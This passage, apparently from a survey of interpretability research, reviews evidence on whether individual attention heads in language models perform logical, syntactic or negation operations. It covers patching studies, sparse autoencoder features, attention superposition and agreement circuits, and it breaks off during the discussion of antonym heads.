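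The patching experiments have a different limitation, which is that they rarely change the operator. In 19,808 of the 20,000 pairs of prompts, the corrupted prompt differs only in its facts. For example, changing "B is False" to "B is True" makes "(¬A or ¬B)" false when A is true. Patching between these prompts traces how the changed fact reaches the answer. When the facts came first, the fact's influence was concentrated at the truth values in early layers, at the end of the expression in middle layers and at the end of the question in late layers. Patching at the operator's position had almost no effect, but this shows only that little information about the changed fact passes through that position. To find out what the operator does, researchers have to change it, as Hong and colleagues did when they found their logical-operator heads in Gemma-2-27B.

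The missing step may not occur in attention heads. Chen and colleagues' ablations show which layers' MLPs matter, but not what those MLPs compute. If the MLPs apply the operator, the deflationary view could be right about heads but wrong about the model as a whole.

The models' errors suggest that they don't apply one general procedure to every formula. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved all the problems based on De Morgan's laws, which relate "not (A and B)" to "not A or not B". On problems based on contradictions such as "A and not A", which are always false, it was right only 54% of the time. For "A or not A", which is always true, putting the expression before the facts reduced accuracy from 86% to 51%. As with the reversed premise in GPT-2 Medium, changing the order had a large effect without changing the logic.

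### Whether suppression can be a way of reasoning

People who think that heads perform logical steps can accept all these mechanisms without giving up their view. An AND gate consists of transistors that only switch currents, yet the gate computes AND. Similarly, suppressing the middle term may be how GPT-2 Medium gets from "All A are B" and "All B are C" to "All A are C". The induction heads that feed head 11.10 respond to the match between the two Bs, and without that match the inference would be invalid. On this view, "suppresses B" and "performs the transitive step" can both be true, because the first describes the implementation and the second describes the function.

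This reply has a drawback, because describing a circuit by its function implies something about new cases. Engineers call the gate an AND gate because it gives the right output for every input. The syllogism circuit meets this standard only partly. It works with new letters, numbers and several forms of affirmative premise, but it fails when an equivalent premise reverses its terms. Kim and colleagues also found a similar pattern of suppression in Pythia-1B, a model that prefers the right letter only 30% of the time.

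Invalid arguments would be a more direct test, but Kim and colleagues studied only valid forms. In the prompt "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are", the completion "C" doesn't follow, because the Bs that are A may not be the Bs that are C. The middle term, "B", still occurs twice in the same places, so every step of the circuit could proceed as before. If head 11.10 suppressed "B" just as strongly in this prompt, its behaviour would depend on repetition, not validity.

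Some versions of the deflationary view are true of any head, so it needs a test too. Every attention head outputs a weighted average of values, so "it only matches and moves information" follows from the architecture and isn't evidence against a logical interpretation. The claim that heads handle only tokens is more specific, and the evidence for it is mixed. The symbol abstraction heads in Llama-3.1 70B match two tokens, but much of their output represents the item's place in the pattern, whatever the token is.

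A useful version of the view would predict that a given head does the same thing in ordinary text as in logic problems. Results for heads 15.14 and 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium support this prediction across a few tasks, and work on head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small shows how researchers could test it on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues did not test head 11.10 this way, and neither did Hong and colleagues with their logical-operator heads. If those heads were active mainly where a text contains an inference, the view would be much harder to defend.

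## The view that the head is the wrong unit

A role label such as "decision head" implies that one head has one function. Supporters of the third view doubt this because a head may have several unrelated functions, or may perform a function only together with other heads. In either case, whether a particular head performs logic or merely copies may have no single answer.

### Heads with several functions

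Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They decomposed each attention layer's output into features, directions in activation space that are each active on few inputs. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of heads do at least two different things.

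One case was checked without using features. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits from earlier in the text and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links. On prompts written for each task, ablating head 10.2 increased the model's prediction error more than ablating any other head in its layer.

The 90% figure depends on which features the researchers judged to be related, and they acknowledge that they may have missed more abstract patterns. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found examples of both kinds in Claude Haiku 3.5. Previous work had studied one early head because it helps compute the width of a line of text. The same head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three functions.

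A second head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to have a broader function, finding relevant content that the model is about to repeat. Its queries, keys and outputs form a single cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has only one function, though they aren't fully convinced.

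A third head shows how controlled prompts can make a label look better than it is. In 185 sentences, five cities were listed as belonging to a country, but one of the five was foreign. The head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. This result suggests the label "not a member of this set", but many of the head's examples from ordinary text didn't clearly fit that label.

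A head can have several functions and still be interpretable. Luger and colleagues point out that it can keep unrelated functions separate by writing their outputs in different directions. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so later components need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

### One behaviour split between two heads

Attention superposition is the idea that models spread functions over several heads to fit in more functions than they have heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* illustrates it with small models trained on rules such as "if 0 occurred earlier, 4 follows 1" and "if 0 occurred earlier, 5 follows 2". One head can't learn both rules without errors because, as in the "keep … in bay" example, what it writes depends only on the token it attends to.

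Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can solve it:

1. Head 0 always attends to the current token. It raises the logit of 4 after 1 and the logit of 5 after 2, as if 0 had occurred.
2. Head 1 attends to 0 if it is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head 0's output.

If head 0 raises the right logit by 5, for example, the effects on the logit of 4 are:

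| Sequence | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 … 1 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Viewed separately, head 0 seems to have memorised pairs of tokens, and head 1 looks like a suppression head. Neither label shows that the two heads together compute a conjunction, favouring 4 only if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1.

Trained models didn't divide the work so neatly, and each head handled some of the rules. The researchers also came to doubt that "superposition" was the right word, since two heads can handle many such rules. Other toy models come closer to the original idea. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes one that packed five attention functions into two heads. In *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, each of two heads boosts several candidate answers, and the right answer is the only one that both boost.

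Evidence from real language models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to reproduce a layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. However, the result could be similar if several heads each performed the same function, even though each head would make sense on its own.

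In 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

### Features in attention outputs

Kissane and colleagues found their features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the output matrix, into one long vector $z$. The autoencoder approximates it as

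$$z \approx \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(z)$ is its strength (usually zero) and $b$ is a constant. Each direction has one segment per head, and the segment's length indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Training on the whole layer allows a feature to span several heads.

In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with its reconstruction preserved 76–99% of what the layer contributes to prediction. The researchers judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable.

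Kissane and colleagues used these features to explain how the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit signal the position of the repeated name, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. They found features that indicate whether the name's first occurrence came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the outputs of the two layers that contain the induction heads. Using outputs from prompts with other names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference. Using outputs from prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

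The word "and" thus has a causal effect in this circuit, but only as a landmark that separates two names.

### Replacing the attention layer

Features of a layer's output describe what its heads wrote but not why they attended where they did. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the whole attention layer with a trained substitute called Lorsa. Lorsa has thousands of small heads that each read and write in a single direction, and only the most active ones contribute at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 in each layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replaced the 32 in each layer, with 128 active at a time.

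He and colleagues used a language model to score how well short descriptions fitted the small heads in Pythia-160M. The small heads scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in six of 24 comparisons, lower in three and about the same in the other 15.

For the prompt "36+62=", three small heads in Llama-3.1-8B carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Retrieving one number, which looks like a single operation, thus consists of several overlapping tests, and the addition is a further step.

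About 25% of the small heads correspond to parts of several original heads. One small head that predicts a repeated "you" is split almost equally between two original heads, but both are induction heads, so each half makes sense alone.

He and colleagues also write that an earlier survey by Kissane and colleagues failed to interpret over 90% of GPT-2's heads. This misdescribes the survey, which found several functions in those heads. Lorsa also has limits. Its small heads share query and key weights in groups of 64 or 128, most of them are inactive, and early attempts failed to find chains of heads like those behind induction.

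### Tracing why a head attends

An attribution graph traces a model's answer to one prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its edges measure how much one feature contributes to another. Early versions treated attention weights as fixed, so they could show that a model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to particular tokens.

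Suppose feature $m$ has strength $a_m$ at the query position, feature $n$ has strength $b_n$ at the key position, and $u_m$ and $u_n$ are their directions. The attention score is then

$$s = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\,(W_Q u_m)\cdot(W_K u_n) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features make the head attend. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

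Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, "concordance heads" attend from the colour in the question to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't match.

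In the yellow prompt, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of just one of these heads could also flip an answer. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

These heads come close to checking whether a statement is true, so an analysis of features has produced evidence that some heads have meaningful functions. But Kamath and colleagues label heads only by their role in the prompt under study, and expect them to do other things in other prompts.

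Other work keeps the original heads and divides up the information they use. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that make heads attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, it finds parts that represent categories and parts that link related items in a prompt.

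### Models trained with sparse weights

Researchers can train a less tangled model instead of untangling an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models' circuits consist of individual neurons and channels (single entries in a vector), which are much smaller units than heads.

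They pruned these models to the smallest circuits that could perform 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP detects quotation marks and records whether they are single or double. A later head uses the detection signal as a key and the type signal as a value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type.

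Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new error tests the explanation more strongly than trying another prompt from the same template.

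Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and some of their nodes still have several functions. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

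*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains an existing GPT-2 model to use sparse attention. After this training, tracing 90% of the influence between features required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions on average. Ordinary models may therefore spread computation over more heads than necessary.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to describe when each individual weight matters, then removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. A weight passed the test if this preserved its effect but using the negated description didn't. On new text, 15.0% and 9.6% of nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. They tested only MLP weights, so the result doesn't show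 whether parts of heads are equally interpretable.

### The case for heads and the costs of features

Heads are part of the architecture, so researchers can ablate or patch them without first training a dictionary, and the results don't depend on how well a dictionary works. Analyzing heads also yields small circuits, such as the 13-head circuit that Hong and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B.

Analyzing features can also show what a whole head does. Kissane and colleagues used features to hypothesize that head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small responds mainly when at least two preceding tokens match, while head 5.5 needs only one. They confirmed this by changing the text so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Similarly, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many learned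 features in MLPs are "neurons in disguise".

One drawback of using features is reconstruction error. Attribution graphs collect whatever the features miss in error nodes, which researchers can't interpret. Because of these nodes, Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how Haiku recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports increasing the share of influence that avoids error nodes by only 0.04 over a comparable method. Its method replaces MLPs but leaves attention unchanged.

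Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Anthropic noted in 2023 that researchers must choose the number of features without knowing whether they are splitting a true feature into many. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features for predicting particular repeated tokens, including one for "board". An induction head applies one rule to all these tokens, so breaking the head into features could make a general rule look like a long list of special cases. Luger and colleagues raise a similar objection to Lorsa and sparse autoencoders, because both give each feature only one output direction.

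Feature labels need the same testing as role labels. Kissane and colleagues compared the "board" feature with a simple rule for when it should be active. The feature closely followed the rule when it was strongly active, but had some false positives when it was weakly active. In a million tokens, they also found 68 cases where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. "Board" was clearly the wrong prediction in these cases, often because another token was a better match. Most features have not been checked in such detail. Attribution graphs are also limited because they explain one prompt at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider unwanted interactions between features a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour more generally.

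### What splitting a head should reveal

Luger and colleagues propose splitting the line-width head into three heads, each with one function, and checking that the three together reproduce the original. A similar experiment could test the two logical-operator heads in Gemma-2-27B, 23.13 and 23.31.

If the head is the right unit, its features should be variants of one function. Some might respond to "and" and others to "or", but changing any of them should affect which fact the model selects. The features might also form one continuous group, like those of the answer-selection head.

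If the head is the wrong unit because it has several functions, some of its features should be unrelated to rules, and removing them should leave the answers to logic problems unchanged. The label "logical-operator head" could then still describe part of the head. Attention superposition would be more damaging to the label, because it predicts that the features that respond to the operator extend into other heads and that the part in 23.13 makes little sense without the rest. Hong and colleagues patched whole heads, so their results are compatible with all three outcomes.

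## Syntactic heads: attention patterns and causal tests

Researchers assigned grammatical functions to heads years before they looked for logical ones. They can test these grammatical claims by comparing a head's attention with large collections of text in which linguists have annotated the relations between words. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether a head that attends along a grammatical relation, such as from a verb to its subject, computes anything about that relation.

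### Heads that follow grammatical relations

In the annotation these studies use, every word in a sentence except one depends on another word. For example, an object depends on its verb, and "the" depends on its noun. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether attention in BERT follows these links. BERT is an early Google transformer that fills in missing words and, unlike GPT-2, can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. For each of its 144 heads, the researchers took the most-attended word as the head's prediction and checked these predictions against annotated newspaper text. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that worked best for each type of link.

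| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "the" or "a" and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| passive "be" and verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| all relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The best head for direct objects was right more than twice as often as the baseline. The advantage was much smaller for subjects, the relation that matters for verb agreement. No single head did well across all relations. A small classifier trained on word vectors and the attention weights of all heads found the right word 77% of the time, so much of the information about syntax seems to be spread over several heads.

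Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. As a control, they tested a BERT with random weights. Its best head identified 13% of objects, compared with 86% for the best head in the trained model, so chance matches among the 384 heads don't explain the trained model's result. They also built a tree for each sentence from the strongest attention links of a single head, but these trees were little better than linking each word to the next. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no head that parses whole sentences.

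Both studies show correlations between attention and grammar. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also removed heads from a translation model. They first labelled some of the 48 heads that process the English sentence. Positional heads attend to a neighbouring word, syntactic heads follow a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a positional baseline, and one head in the first layer attends to the rarest words. They then multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 that measures overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points. The positional and syntactic heads were among the last to be removed.

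This is causal evidence that the surviving heads help with translation, but it doesn't isolate their grammatical function. The metric measures overall translation quality. The English side of the model also kept training during pruning, so these heads could have learned new functions.

*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) cites heads like these as evidence that language models process syntax in a nearly discrete way. One example is a BERT head that attends sharply from "its" to "plant", the noun that "its" modifies. Whether such heads support that conclusion depends on how much an attention pattern reveals about what a head does.

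### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that attention weights don't reveal why a model gives its answer. The study used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then average the results with a single attention layer. One network classified a film review as negative while attending mostly to "waste", but a different set of weights, focused on "was", produced practically the same prediction. Attention also correlated only weakly with how much each word affected the output. For film reviews, the average correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37.

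Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that the alternative weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic test, so their existence doesn't prove that the learned weights are uninformative. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) warns that researchers must be extremely careful when drawing conclusions from attention patterns. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the wider debate unlikely to be resolved soon.

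When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer, the correlation for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention to a word is a better guide when the vector at that word represents only that word. This matters for claims about syntactic heads because a transformer's earlier layers may already have recorded at "to" in "The keys to the cabinet" that "keys" is plural. A later head could therefore copy the subject's number without attending to the subject, or attend to the subject and copy something else.

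### Swapping the number of the subject

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test because changing one word changes the right answer. In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb must agree with "key", although "cabinets" is closer. Replacing "key" with "keys" makes "are" correct. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied causal mediation analysis to sentences like these. If $y = p(\text{are})/p(\text{is})$, then

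$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y_{\text{keys}}}{y_{\text{key}}} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \frac{y_{\text{key, patched}}}{y_{\text{key}}} - 1$$

where "patched" means that the prompt still contains "key" but one component has the value it would have with "keys". Suppose $y$ is 0.1 for "key" and 20 for "keys". The total effect is $20/0.1 - 1 = 199$. If patching one neuron raises $y$ from 0.1 to 0.15, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.5.

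In GPT-2, the indirect effects of the most important neurons grew towards the last layers when the subject and verb were adjacent. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers. Finlayson and colleagues took this as evidence of two mechanisms.

The researchers found no agreement head. The heads' indirect effects in GPT-2 Small were positive about as often as negative and nearly cancelled out, so the researchers suggested these effects might be noise. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results, but two of the heads simply attended to the second and fifth words of the prompt. The study therefore shows a causal role for neurons, but its evidence on heads is close to negative. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) does describe heads in GPT-2 that attend from the verb position to the subject.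 Its circuit also contains heads that spread their attention over all earlier words and heads that mostly attend to their own position. Its author calls this sorting by attention pattern inconclusive.

### A head that writes number without focusing on the subject

Later experiments on other models gave a much clearer result. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Gemma 2B on English and Spanish sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. When they patched each head's output at the last position, head 13.7 had the largest effect in both languages.

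In English, this head attends broadly across the sentence and hardly focuses on the subject. Head 17.4 focuses on the subject noun, as expected of a syntactic head, but has a smaller effect. Ranking the two heads by how closely their attention follows the grammatical relation would have wrongly put 17.4 first.

Most of the direct effect on the verb comes from later MLPs, especially a single neuron in layer 13. Positive activation of this neuron promotes "are" and "were", while negative activation promotes "is" and "has". The output of head 13.7 raises the neuron's activation for plural subjects and lowers it for singular ones. Singular and plural subjects form two clearly separate groups along the direction in which the head's outputs vary most. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took this direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones, which changed the predicted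 verb from singular to plural. Subtracting it had the reverse effect, and the most likely tokens other than verbs stayed mostly the same.

The experiment identifies both a causal effect and the information responsible for it, which neither attention patterns nor whole-head patching can do. The researchers found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects.

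*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. The prompts asked for a verb form with the pattern "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense", followed by a pronoun. The important heads were more similar among languages that change the verb to match the subject than among languages that don't. English became more similar to the first group only in the third person singular, the one form it marks ("she speaks"). The 20 most important heads gave the pronoun an average of 29% of their attention in languages with agreement and 18% in languages without it. Gidi and colleagues describe these heads as the routing part of agreement, and note that MLPs may read, transform or amplify what the heads deliver.

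### Three steps of agreement in Pythia-1B

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced more of the process in Pythia-1B, an open model with 128 heads. They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Their final circuit contains one head and 18 MLP neurons:

1. **Marking the number.** At the subject, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words.
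2. **Moving it.** Head 13.7 carries this information to the last position. (It has the same number as the head in Gemma 2B by coincidence.)
3. **Choosing the verb form.** Eight neurons in the last two layers respond to the number that arrives. Three promote the right verb form and five work against it.

To measure the head's contribution, Yao and colleagues used the average log-ratio $G$ of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. For the original prompts $G$ is 3.48, and for the prompts with the other number it is −3.48 when measured for the same verb. Mean-ablating the head reduces $G$ to 1.15. Replacing its output with its output for the other number reduces $G$ to −1.25, so on average the model now prefers the wrong verb. They define

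$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 1.15}{3.48} \approx 67\%, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-1.25)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 68\%$$

One of the 128 heads therefore accounts for about two thirds of the behaviour on either measure. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output has nearly the same effect as the whole output, and the other 255 dimensions have almost none.

All of this suggests that the head moves information about grammatical number rather than computing it. The architecture also supports this view. A head is linear once its attention weights are fixed, so any number signal in its output must already be present at the positions it attends to. The exception would be a head that attends to different positions for singular and plural subjects. In the GPT-2 circuit for verb conjugation, at least, the attention of the broadly attending heads changed only slightly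 when the subject's number changed.

The origin of the number signal is less certain. Yao and colleagues suggest that the MLP in layer 0 constructs it, but ablating this MLP at the subject did so much general damage that they left it out of the circuit. Experiments on other models also point to early layers and MLPs. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that disturbing a small class of neurons in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B greatly increased agreement errors, while disturbing later layers had much weaker effects. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) reports that MLPs made 65% of the causal contribution to syntactic transformations and attention made 35%. These shares come from zero ablation, so they indicate how much the model depends on each kind of component, not what it does.

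### Choosing the right noun

Agreement also requires the model to use the number of "key" and ignore that of "cabinets". If heads compute anything grammatical, it is most likely this selection, which depends on their query and key vectors.

The experiments on Pythia-1B test this step only indirectly. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the subject's number, so patching between them can't detect whether head 13.7 also picks up the other noun's number. The model as a whole does favour the subject. It was right on 94.8% of pairs and erred only when the other noun had the opposite number.

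The head doesn't seem to rely on a simple rule such as reading the first noun. Yao and colleagues put phrases such as "At the office" before the subject, and swapping the circuit's activations was still 85% sufficient to change the verb. But earlier components may have already marked the noun as the subject, in which case the head only has to find the mark. Some of the information the head carries also comes from positions other than the subject's. Patching only the head's input from the preposition "to" had about half as much effect as patching only its input from the subject, so earlier components must have copied the subject's number to that position.

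A more direct test would use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain "cabinet" or "cabinets". If the head selects the subject, its output should hardly change. Researchers could then patch in the head's keys from prompts where another noun is the subject, much as Hong and colleagues did when they swapped the positions of two rules.

The head isn't the only route for agreement either. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the model still preferred the right verb by a similar margin, but swapping the circuit's activations was only 42% sufficient, compared with 83% without the adverb. The heads the model relied on also changed during training, while its ability to choose the right verb remained. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model already got 99% of pairs right, but it relied mostly on heads 15.7 and 15.2. By step 18,000,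 head 13.7 had become the most important. The leading head also changed in six of ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model.

### Agreement circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from sparse autoencoder features because they consider heads and neurons too hard to interpret, and they tested each feature's causal role. According to Yao and colleagues, the resulting agreement circuits for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B have fewer than 250 nodes. These circuits show the causal effects of features that people can label, but they don't identify which heads are responsible. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also studies components smaller than heads. Ablating the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical phenomenon reduced accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units.

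Other grammatical behaviour does seem to depend on single heads in some models. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that patching one head in Llama 3 8B or Aya Expanse can shift a translation towards the sentence structure of another prompt, and that this has a weaker effect on the output language. In a third model, mGPT, the effect was spread more widely.

### Sentences with a missing object

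Filler-gap sentences require a model to track a missing word. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" (the filler) is the object of "liked", so the place after the verb (the gap) stays empty. If "that" replaces "who", the verb needs an object, such as "her". Linguists see the same dependency in questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the man that the boss scared".

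Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models treat them alike. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction $a$ of length one in the model's activations and exchanges only the part of an activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

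They trained the direction on all but one of the constructions and tested it on the one left out. If the exchange still changes the model's prediction, the constructions share a representation that the model uses. This is causal evidence about the residual stream, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, point out that different heads could produce similar representations in the residual stream. They found that learned directions worked poorly on sentences with new vocabulary and templates, whereas ordinary activation patching gave consistent results. With patching, they found that the same three heads in Pythia-1B (7.5, 7.6 and 9.2) matter across seven filler-gap constructions. A control task that linked capitals to countries over a similar distance showed a different pattern. They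 propose that early MLPs encode the filler's role, the heads move this information to the verb, and later MLPs turn it into a prediction. The MLPs and heads divide the work in the same way for agreement.

Kumon and Yanaka next multiplied the outputs of the three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Amplifying the heads improved accuracy on most filler-gap patterns where it wasn't already near the maximum, including patterns with missing subjects, which the researchers hadn't used to find the heads. It didn't noticeably change the results for island effects, which are restrictions on where a gap may occur. This would make sense if the heads only signal that a filler has not yet been matched with a gap, and don't apply the rules about where the gap can be.

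The researchers found no such shared heads for "any" and "ever", which English allows after words such as "no", "if" and "only". The important components varied across the eight contexts they tested, perhaps because these contexts depend on meaning as well as structure.

Amplifying the three filler-gap heads also improved subject-verb agreement, but only in sentences where a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb. One of these heads, 7.6, ranked third in importance for agreement in Yao and colleagues' experiments on the same model, although its score was only 6.4%. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these heads may help with distant grammatical relations in general, in which case the label "filler-gap head" would be too narrow.

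## Negation: suppression or a new representation

Negation is hard for a model that only adds up the evidence from each word. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the logit of "Italy". In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "amphibian" raises the logit of "frog" and "not" doesn't raise the logit of any animal, so adding their effects gives the wrong answer. The model has to combine the two words somewhere, and the three views of heads lead to different predictions about how.

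If particular heads perform logical steps, some head should apply "not" to whatever follows it. If heads only match, move and suppress tokens, a model asked for an animal that is not an amphibian should favour animals in general and suppress the amphibians. If the single head is the wrong unit of analysis, the model should build a representation of "not an amphibian" over several layers, with no single head responsible.

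### What one head can do with "not"

These models can't look ahead, so the position of "not" never holds information about "amphibian". The two words can meet at the position of "amphibian" at the earliest. Let $y$ be the residual stream there without the negation, and $n$ what an earlier head adds when it copies "not" to that position. A later head that attends there with weight $A$ writes

$$A\,W_O W_V (y + n) = A\,W_O W_V\,y + A\,W_O W_V\,n$$

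if one ignores the rescaling that models apply before each layer. At a given attention weight, the last term is the same for every negated word. It can't favour "solid" after "not gas" and "America" after "not in Asia". For a head to respond to the combination, either "not" must change where the head attends, or an earlier component, such as an MLP, must have combined the words already.

A single head could still come close to applying "not" if its value and output matrices turned each word into its opposite and its keys made it attend only to words that follow "not". Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, found heads that meet the first condition. From the weights alone, they computed how much each head raises the logit of every token when it attends to a given word. They counted a head as an antonym head if, for at least 15% of about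 90 pairs such as "love" and "hate", the antonym was among the 10 tokens it raised most (25 in Llama models). Each of the six models they tested had between 5 and 15 antonym heads. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores computed from the weights had a correlation of 0.86 with what the heads wrote on real prompts.

The best antonym head in Llama-3.1 8B covered only 37% of the pairs, and the best in the 70B model covered 62%. The method leaves out the query and key matrices, so it can't show whether these heads attend to "hot" more in "not hot" than in "hot and". Antonyms are also a poor substitute for negation, since something that is not hot may be warm, and "amphibian" has no antonym.

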